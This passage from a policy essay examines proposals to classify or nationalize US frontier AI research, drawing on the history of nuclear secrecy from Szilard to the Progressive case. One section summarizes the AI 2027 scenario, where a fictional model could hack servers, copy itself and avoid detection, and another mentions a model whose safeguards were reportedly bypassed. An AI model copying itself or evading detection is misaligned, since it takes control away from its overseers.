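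Kuiken dismissed the fear of setting off an arms race by saying one was already under way. Gwern asked what the United States would do if it won. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and would rush to copy or steal it, so the winner might have only a year or two to use its lead. The recommendation does not cover what should happen in that time.

### Andreessen's account of meetings in Washington

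In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen described officials who wanted far more secrecy than the commission's text called for. He said on *Honestly*, the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast, that Biden administration officials had told him that spring that they wanted a few large companies to build AI under tight government control. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already taught everywhere, by his account, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics of AI if it decided it needed to.

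Andreessen did not name the officials. In January 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had gone to Washington in May 2024 and met senior White House staff. No official has publicly confirmed the remark about physics, and no recording or notes are public. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and he told the story while explaining why he had turned to Donald Trump, so he had reasons to make the meetings sound as bad as possible.

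The Biden administration's published policies did not go nearly that far. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. In July 2024, two months after the trip that Andreessen described to Douthat, the Commerce Department recommended against restricting downloadable model weights for the time being. An official could still have made the remark in private, perhaps to show how far the government could go, but the remark is poor evidence of a plan.

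Officials could not make mathematics already in textbooks secret again. A realistic version of such a plan would have covered new, unpublished methods and required either government contracts or an act of Congress. Congress passed such a law for nuclear weapons, so the comparison Andreessen attributes to the officials had some basis.

### From the slogan to the Genesis Mission

Officials kept using the Manhattan Project label after the change of administration. Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Wright's department later posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. These slogans changed no secrecy rules.

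President Trump's November 2025 order establishing the Genesis Mission requires outside partners who use its data, models and computers to go through vetting and follow existing rules on classification, privacy and export control, but it creates no new category of secret.

It also protects company secrets. A CAFE commentary quotes a clause that calls for policies on ownership, licensing and "trade-secret protections", and objects that taxpayers fund the research while the commercial terms are settled later. These protections could matter as much to outside observers as classification, because a company might be able to withhold a method developed with public help even if no official thought it dangerous enough to classify.

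An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argues that the comparison with the 1940s is also misleading because the federal government ran the original project, whereas in the Genesis Mission it has become "a mere tenant" of the technology companies. This matters for secrecy because using a company's product does not give officials the right to classify the methods behind it.

The mission also differs from the program the commission wanted, because its goals do not include acquiring AGI. Congress had not created an AGI program by December 2026.

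The commission's 2025 annual report described a different Chinese strength, the "interlocking innovation flywheels" in Chinese industry, in which progress in one sector helps related sectors. *Two Loops*, a USCC research paper published in March 2026, adds that open models speed this up because factories, logistics networks and robot makers can use them cheaply. Classifying American methods might slow the improvement of future Chinese models, but it would do little about this process because Chinese factories would keep the models they already have.

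### Gibbons's critique of the nuclear comparison

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the comparison between AI and those weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies and is misdirecting AI policy. But she finds it useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A government project would not necessarily solve this problem, since it could move the decision from several chief executives to one president.

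Unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills directly, a released model does harm later, when people use it for malicious purposes. Gibbons quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a powerful capability that people can use and improve. This is a better argument against treating models as secrets than against protecting training methods, because a company can sell access to a model without revealing how it was trained. Keeping a model as secret as a warhead would mean withholding it from the public and giving up most of its civilian benefits.

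Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A program "dedicated to racing" would probably leave it with less of both. According to an op-ed in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among atomic scientists concerned about the bomb. Government review of what people with security clearances publish could similarly suppress AI researchers' warnings to the public.

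## Nationalization scenarios and how much secrecy each implies

People who call for nationalizing AI may want the government to own the companies, or only to direct their work. Neither arrangement determines how secret the work would be. Northrop Grumman, a shareholder-owned company, builds the B-21 bomber under heavy classification. Swiss public institutions released a language model called Apertus in 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, so it is weak evidence that a government would be as open with a frontier model.

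A government can control AI companies without making their research secret. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Beijing steers private AI companies through data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Beijing has little need to own these companies, and a takeover could drive away the researchers who make them useful. Many of the companies still let anyone download their models.

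American proposals take four main forms.

| Form | Who would own the work | Who would direct it | What would be secret | What outside observers would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government project | The government, or companies under contract to it | Project leaders, with a board that could stop them | Methods, weights and most test results | Redacted reports and leaks |
| Gradual control through existing powers | Private shareholders | The companies, within limits set by officials | Work done for the government, plus trade secrets | Commercial models, but not government versions |
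| Public equity stakes | Private shareholders and the public | Company managers, with some public votes | Trade secrets, as now | About what they see now |
| Public national laboratories | The government | Public managers answerable to Congress | Little, if the founders' promises held | Open models and published research |

### One government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has merged all AGI development into one project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether creating it would be wise. Like the projects Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers described, it would keep its data centers disconnected from outside networks.

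The government might not have to buy any company to nationalize frontier AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could use it to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

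A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a model at a new scale or use a finished one for research. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, and the riskiest decisions would need a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

The technical teams would report every quarter, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Those reports would go to the board, a few officials, the internal auditors and a team that estimates risk. Outsiders would see only what the government's auditors published. If the project were a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general would report on it to Congress twice a year. Those reports to Congress become public within 60 days,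 with anything that could threaten national security removed. The public might therefore learn that staff had skipped a safety test, but not what the model could do.

Under one of the paper's contingency plans, if the project stopped because a model had become too dangerous, the United States would tell China about the pause and ideally offer evidence of the danger that China could verify. The plan does not mention telling the American public, so China could learn more than the public does.

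A separate team would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this team would need less stringent clearances and could work with foreign governments, because its technology would be less sensitive than the models.

### Gradual control through existing powers

Some analysts expect "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government gains more and more control over AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review article calls this the most likely path in the United States. Officials would first demand information and tests, then set conditions on training runs and releases, and later move some of the work into secure facilities and "classified development streams". They would consider taking over a company only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

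Research would become secret gradually. A company could sell one model to the public while building a stronger one for an intelligence agency under a classified contract. Outside observers could test the public model thoroughly and still not know how much more capable the classified one was.

A partly similar case occurred in 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it to selected organizations. In June, reports suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had told the public that the model existed and roughly why it was dangerous, but the public could not test it.

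Officials can also keep their reasons secret. When the government temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, over a reported way around its safeguards, it gave the company no evidence or specifics, according to The Cairo Review.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about control of a finished product, so making the company's research secret would not have settled it. Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems but ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back. The case for the Pentagon's position is that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military uses. Anthropic argued that a developer should be able to set limits on what its model does.

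The dispute did not end in a takeover. If the June reports about Mythos were right, at least one part of the military establishment was still using Anthropic's models months later. In December, Anthropic still had private investors. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review article describes as contingency planning.

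### Public shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would make them pay a one-time tax in stock. The tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund could not sell the shares or use its money to bail the companies out.

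Senator Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

For outside observers, the voting rights attached to the public's shares matter more than the shares' financial value. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use those votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders objects to billionaires deciding the future of AI "behind closed doors", so he is not asking for secret research. But his announcement does not promise the public any information about what the companies are developing. The commission might learn a lot that it is not allowed to disclose.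 It would also have a reason to keep valuable methods from competitors, since the fund would lose money if the companies lost their lead.

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. On June 5 he said of the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He talked about sharing the companies' success with Americans and said he had spoken to all the companies. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicted him about at least one of them, Anthropic.

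OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake since early 2025. By July 2026 he was proposing that each leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress.

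Altman's plan and Sanders's bill differ mainly in how much power they would give the public. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can collect dividends but rarely block a decision, while one with half can block any decision that needs a majority. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the bill.

Neither plan would make research much more secret. The government already owns 10% of the chip maker Intel and is its largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. That stake did not by itself make Intel's chip designs state secrets, because a shareholder does not own the company's information.

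Congress had not passed the Sanders bill by December 2026. Roll Call had called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. There was also no public sign that a leading AI laboratory had given shares to the government.

### Public national laboratories

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose the most open of the four forms in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic failed financially, the government would take over their research and run it like its national laboratories. The data centers would become something like public water or power utilities, often with local or regional owners.

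Congress would oversee the laboratories, which would make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. The laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and try to make AI as useful as possible. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and those who objected could leave.

If Schneier and Sanders's proposal worked as intended, outside observers would see far more than they do now. But national laboratories can also do secret work, and some of the best known in America design nuclear weapons. Once the government owned the companies' research, it could classify that research. Schneier and Sanders want openness, but a later administration could use the same laboratories for secret work unless Congress had required openness by law.

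Supporters of classification would object that an open laboratory gives its methods to China. Schneier and Sanders point out that Chinese and freely available models are only a few months behind the best American ones. That reduces the loss from openness, though a few months could still matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly.

The plan depends on a financial collapse, which had not happened by December 2026.

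### The secrecy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might develop over the following few years. It spells out who would know what if a company kept its best models to itself. As a scenario, it is not evidence of what companies or governments are doing.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release it and uses it for its own research. Only a small group knows everything Agent-2 can do: the team that works on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese government spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years.

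The public catches up a little in July, when trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing a smaller version of Agent-3, a model it has had since March. So the public is roughly four to six months behind. But Agent-2 had already tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improved its methods, and at that rate a six-month lag would equal about a year and a half of ordinary progress. In October a whistleblower tells the press about a still more advanced model.

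In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies, according to a passage quoted in a comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Those companies' releases had pushed OpenBrain in July to show the public what it had, and after the shutdown no American rival is left to apply that pressure.

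Like the fictional company in the story, Anthropic kept a dangerous model, Mythos, from the public. But Anthropic announced the model, while the fictional company limited knowledge of Agent-2's abilities to a small group.

### Warnings about nationalization

Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading AI laboratories. Lichtenberg reported that Karp had been telling other technology executives this for six months. Karp thought companies were inviting nationalization by boasting that AI had let them fire much of their workforce. He was warning against nationalization and did not ask for secrecy. He gave no date, so the lack of a takeover by December does not prove him wrong.

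People were still calling for nationalization that autumn. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize the AI companies without bailing out their owners. Ackerman also objects that the industry is becoming part of the "Security State", which is hard to reconcile with federal ownership unless the government changes too.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Senator Sanders's plan, though he joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public. In Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he warns that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He fears a government AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior. That danger would be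 greatest if nobody outside the government could examine the system, and much smaller with a fund that only holds 5% of a company and pays out dividends.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to both government shares in AI companies and outright government ownership, which he treats as versions of the same mistake. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing the winners. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Both plans may be mistakes for innovation, but they would have very different effects on what the public could find out.

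By December, the government had not taken over any leading AI company, which was the outcome Sacks and Thierer had wanted. It is hard to say how much their arguments contributed, since Trump had spoken warmly of public stakes within hours of Sacks's warning.

### One project or several?

The best argument that a single project would tighten secrecy is that spies would have fewer places to attack. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists this among the advantages of centralization.

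Suppose that five companies know roughly the same methods, and that each has a 20% chance of losing them to spies in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five loses them is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A single project with the same defenses would have a 20% chance of having its methods stolen. Even if spies concentrated on it and doubled the risk to 40%, its methods would still be safer than the five companies'. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the companies know much the same things. If each company had different secrets, a thief would have to break into all five to get what a single break-in at the project would provide.

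A single project would also stop some leaks that don't involve hacking. Employees could no longer take methods from one American company to another, and the project would not need to impress customers or investors with hints about its next model.

Outside observers also learn about AI from those hints, which leads to the best argument on the other side. Suppose officials say the project cannot slow down because China is two months behind. Today a journalist could compare several companies' models with the Chinese ones, and ask people at one company whether another's claims were plausible. With only one project, the people making the claim would also control the evidence about American AI. They would have the most powerful AI in the country, and everyone else would have to take their word for what it could do and why they needed it.

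*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate office track rivals, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. That would help with the conflict of interest, but the office would still be part of the government, and the public could not independently check its estimates.

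The paper leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, although it says the project should prepare for an attempted coup by its own members. It also points out that a handful of companies already have a great deal of power over AI. A government project would at least answer to elected officials. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is safe, but merging several companies into one project would still leave fewer people able to contradict its leaders.

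*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralization, concedes that having many developers could make it harder to agree on high safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson weigh both sides and conclude, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are also unsure whether it would ease the race with China, since a bigger American lead might discourage China from racing or push it to go faster.

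## Nuclear physics: secrecy from 1939 to the Progressive case

American nuclear secrecy began with physicists censoring themselves while their government declined to get involved. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, particles found in atomic nuclei. This splitting is called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

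### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In New York in January 1939, he heard about fission and asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep further work quiet. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

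On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. In recollections published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard said that a cable might follow. When none came, the French assumed that he had dropped the idea. In March, experiments in Paris and New York both showed that fission does release neutrons. The French published their result, while the Columbia group asked its journal to delay publication.

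Szilard thought secrecy was still worthwhile because nobody had published how many neutrons each fission released. He and his friends proposed that laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing, and the laboratories would share manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

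The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep truly important results from military experts because the subject was already public, an objection that critics of AI secrecy still make. He also doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, but he agreed to go along with the plan.

Joliot refused in early April. Weart writes that Joliot's team believed in open science and feared losing both credit and research money to anyone who broke the agreement. They knew of the plan only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and a news report suggested that American results were already leaking. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, Smyth writes only that Joliot apparently refused because an American journal had printed one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart's account is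 probably more complete because he had the cables and interviews with participants.

On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard had persuaded most of the laboratories he needed, but the French refusal was enough to defeat his plan for secrecy.

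### The voluntary censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. When Szilard pressed a government committee about secrecy in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later made the same measurement, got the wrong result and gave up on carbon. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never obtained enough of it.

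This is some of the best evidence in the nuclear record that withholding a single result can slow a rival, though Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The benefit depended on a German mistake that nobody in New York could have counted on. Secrecy also misled friends, because French scientists who had escaped to Britain, and the British who followed their lead, passed over carbon too.

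Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a finding from Berkeley that was the first step in Turner's process. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection with fission, and because they had never heard Turner's argument, they could not know that their result was sensitive.

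Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then found a method that worked. As chairman of a subcommittee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him any uranium paper they had doubts about publishing. Members of the subcommittee read each paper by mail and decided whether the journal could print it. If they held a paper back, only a few researchers would see it until it was published later, with its original date so that the authors got credit. Within weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research.

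Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed cooperation from American editors rather than from a laboratory in Paris. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

### Compartmentalization and the Smyth Report

Scientists also introduced compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that each person knew only the part they needed. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the practice to the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists set up in June 1940 to help the armed forces. Its leaders wanted to convince skeptical officers that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later said that such strict rules had not been necessary.

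General Leslie Groves applied the principle much more strictly when he ran the Manhattan Project. Quist says that this strictness significantly delayed the work at least once. It also allegedly almost caused a nuclear accident at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. Soviet spies knew that the United States was developing an atomic bomb, but the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) says that most Americans did not know this on the day before the bombing of Hiroshima.

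On August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the government published its own history of the atomic bomb project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. According to *The Physics-Bias of the Smyth Report*, President Truman personally approved the release. The report explained the project's general science and organization, but the technical specifications stayed secret, including even basic physical properties of the heaviest elements. In a passage that the University of Utah library quotes, Smyth wrote that questions about the wider implications of the work "should be debated by the people", who could not decide wisely without information. The government had already used the bomb twice by then, so the public could debate only what to do next.

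### How Restricted Data works

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 separated basic science, which could be shared freely, from related technical information, which officials could restrict. Congress found this distinction hard to draw, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for control. The final law put nearly everything about atomic energy into one category, Restricted Data.

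A Senate committee admitted at the time that nuclear secrets were largely secrets of nature, which other nations "can and will discover", and that keeping them gave only temporary protection. Even temporary protection is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since delaying another nation's nuclear weapons by a few years can matter a great deal.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the first law, defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects:

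- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exception is data that the government has declassified. This definition is the basis of the "born secret" doctrine, though neither law contains that phrase. Suppose a physicist with no clearance or government money works out a better way to enrich uranium.

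1. The method concerns the production of special nuclear material, so it is Restricted Data as soon as she thinks of it. No official has to mark it or even know that it exists.
2. She may keep her notes. Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that no law forbids merely possessing Restricted Data, and a private researcher who has never had access to such data does not have to submit her work for review.
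3. She must apply for a patent or report the invention to the department. The department sees any patent application and can ask for a secrecy order, which forbids her to disclose the invention.
4. If she publishes the method with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, she commits a crime. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop her in advance.
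5. The secrecy ends only when the government declassifies the method.

Since 1998, a regulation has made classification less automatic by requiring a personal, written decision from the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary before privately produced information is treated as Restricted Data. The first such decision came in June 2001 and covered a laser process for separating isotopes, the different forms of an element.

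Congress never made clear whether it meant to cover private work. In 1947 the Attorney General found "considerable indication" that it did, but suggested adding words to remove the doubt, and Congress did not add them. For decades officials mostly avoided the question by asking for cooperation. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. When a Michigan company began research on laser fusion, officials revived the practice of signing contracts that provided no money but gave the government a legal basis for control.

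### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government went to court for the first time against a private party that refused to cooperate. Freelance writer Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. Morland (2005) describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist. He wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about the weapons, and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe.

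In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine said it would publish everything unless a court stopped it. On March 9 Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication, and on March 26 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, to last until he decided the case.

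This was a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. US courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, gave three reasons for treating the magazine differently: the Pentagon Papers were about the past, the government had not convincingly explained how they threatened national security, and no specific law covered them.

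Much of the argument concerned whether the article contained a secret. The magazine said that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. In June, Knoll told MPR (1979), a radio network, that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan, Illinois. The injunction also prevented Knoll from confirming or denying what others published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public.

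The government accepted that some of the information was public, but said nobody had correctly described the American design before. Bethe supported the government in an affidavit, although officials had cut his own article in 1950. An expert for the magazine used one of Bethe's published articles as a source.

Warren agreed with the government that facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. He didn't think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s whose equation did not fully account for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction, a mistake that nobody noticed for about a year.

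The judge's main argument was that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but the damage might later be put right, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. This argument is strong if publication makes such a war more likely. It is also very hard for a publisher to answer, because almost any restriction looks small next to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The same reasoning would apply to any AI method that officials described as a possible cause of catastrophe.

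The injunction failed because a newspaper published much the same information. In August a California computer programmer, Charles Hansen, sent a letter on hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained an order against a student-oriented paper in Berkeley that was about to print it. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which no court had restrained, published the letter. On September 17 the Justice Department said it would drop both cases because the information was now public.

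Hansen's letter suggests that capable outsiders could work out the secret. It is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, because by then the Secretary of Defense had filed a public affidavit in the lawsuit saying that Morland's article correctly described, in general, how a hydrogen bomb works. Government weapons experts were normally not supposed to confirm or deny such articles. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator asking for an investigation of the government's disclosures. Officials classified their letter and released it almost a year later, the day before a congressional hearing on the case.

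No higher court ruled on the injunction. Warren had found the law neither too vague nor too broad, but he had not expressly discussed the born secret doctrine. It therefore remained unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private person's own ideas as secret from the moment they arise, and whether facts that anyone can find in a library can still be Restricted Data. A similar law for AI would raise the same doubts.

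The government announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on its defense and did not get the money back. The Energy Department insisted that the law had worked, since judges had enforced it. A congressman asked one of the department's lawyers whether the threat of using the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, and the lawyer answered that this "may very well be true". The threat alone can silence a researcher who can't afford a year in court.

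### What outsiders could tell

Secrecy alerted a Soviet physicist that the United States was working on something important. According to the historian David Holloway, quoted by the House committee, Georgy Flyorov and a colleague had been candidates for a Stalin Prize for discovering that uranium can split spontaneously. A referee advised against the award because foreign scientists had shown no interest. In early 1942 Flyorov looked through American and British journals and found nothing about fission. Fermi, Szilard and other leading physicists had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay.

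Flyorov was right that the silence meant something, but he could not infer from it how far the Americans had got, because Breit's voluntary censorship had begun two years before the Manhattan Project. Flyorov's letter was also not the only reason for the Soviet program. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to a 1944 letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, Stalin acted after both pressure from scientists and intelligence reports. Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists had published so freely before. He would have learned much less from silence in a field where companies had long kept their methods to themselves, as AI companies do.

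American intelligence later had to judge Soviet progress despite similar secrecy, and judged it poorly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949.

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
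| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Same as July 1948 |

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) put the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic test almost four years too late, and called even mid-1950 only "remotely possible". After the test, the agency's director said the error was only a few months, which is roughly true of the earliest date but not of the most probable one. Britain's intelligence committee forecast January 1951 in its own 1948 estimate, which was closer than the CIA's most probable date.

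In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA's staff historian, Steury (2005), explains that the agency's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers who expected to follow Soviet research through published papers. By March 1948, the agency's sources were reporting that the Soviet Union was no longer releasing any useful science. The analysts relied instead on what they could estimate, above all the supply of uranium ore, and assumed that Soviet work would take about as long as American work had.

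Secrecy was only part of the reason for the mistake. An informant at an East German chemical plant reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for processing uranium, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead. They also did not believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets.

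These analysts had clearances, informants and captured documents, and still badly underestimated how soon a rival would succeed. Secrecy also made large overestimates easier, such as wartime scientists' view of German progress and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The public had far less information than the analysts, and no good way to tell whether its government was overestimating or underestimating a rival.

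### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

A stolen bomb design is of little use to a country that has no plutonium or enriched uranium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is therefore designed to control materials more than knowledge. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which companies mass-produce for ordinary customers. The Soviets, however, built a bomb using ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium, while the United States controlled ore that was at least half uranium. Better methods can similarly make up for a shortage of chips, so counting chips can be a misleading way to judge AI progress.

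Far more people worked on the bomb than now develop methods at the leading AI laboratories. *The Manhattan Project* puts the workforce at about 130,000 at its peak, but only about 20 officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. Groves could divide the work among separate factories whose workers did not know what they were making. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to AI laboratories' most important secrets. A smaller workforce should be easier to vet, but its knowledge would be harder to divide if researchers need to understand much of the system to improve it.

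Congress could restrict the whole subject of atomic energy in 1946 with little immediate effect on most Americans, because it had no place in their lives. Within seven years, companies that wanted to build reactors were pressing for access. Oscar Ruebhausen, a lawyer who led a New York bar committee on atomic energy, complained to Congress in 1953 that the government had restricted "an entire science", which it had not done with electronics or chemistry. The 1954 law gave industry more access and made declassification easier. AI already has many civilian products, so pressure to open up the research would begin immediately. The government still protected weapon designs after it let companies build reactors, and a defender of secrecy could cite this as a model for AI. It would be a good model if officials could separate dangerous AI methods from useful ones as clearly.

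People can learn a surprising amount about a bomb by watching it explode. Warren noted in his opinion that the physicist G. I. Taylor had worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The textbook version of the calculation needs only the density of the air, the radius of the fireball and the time since the explosion:

energy ≈ air density × radius⁵ ÷ time²

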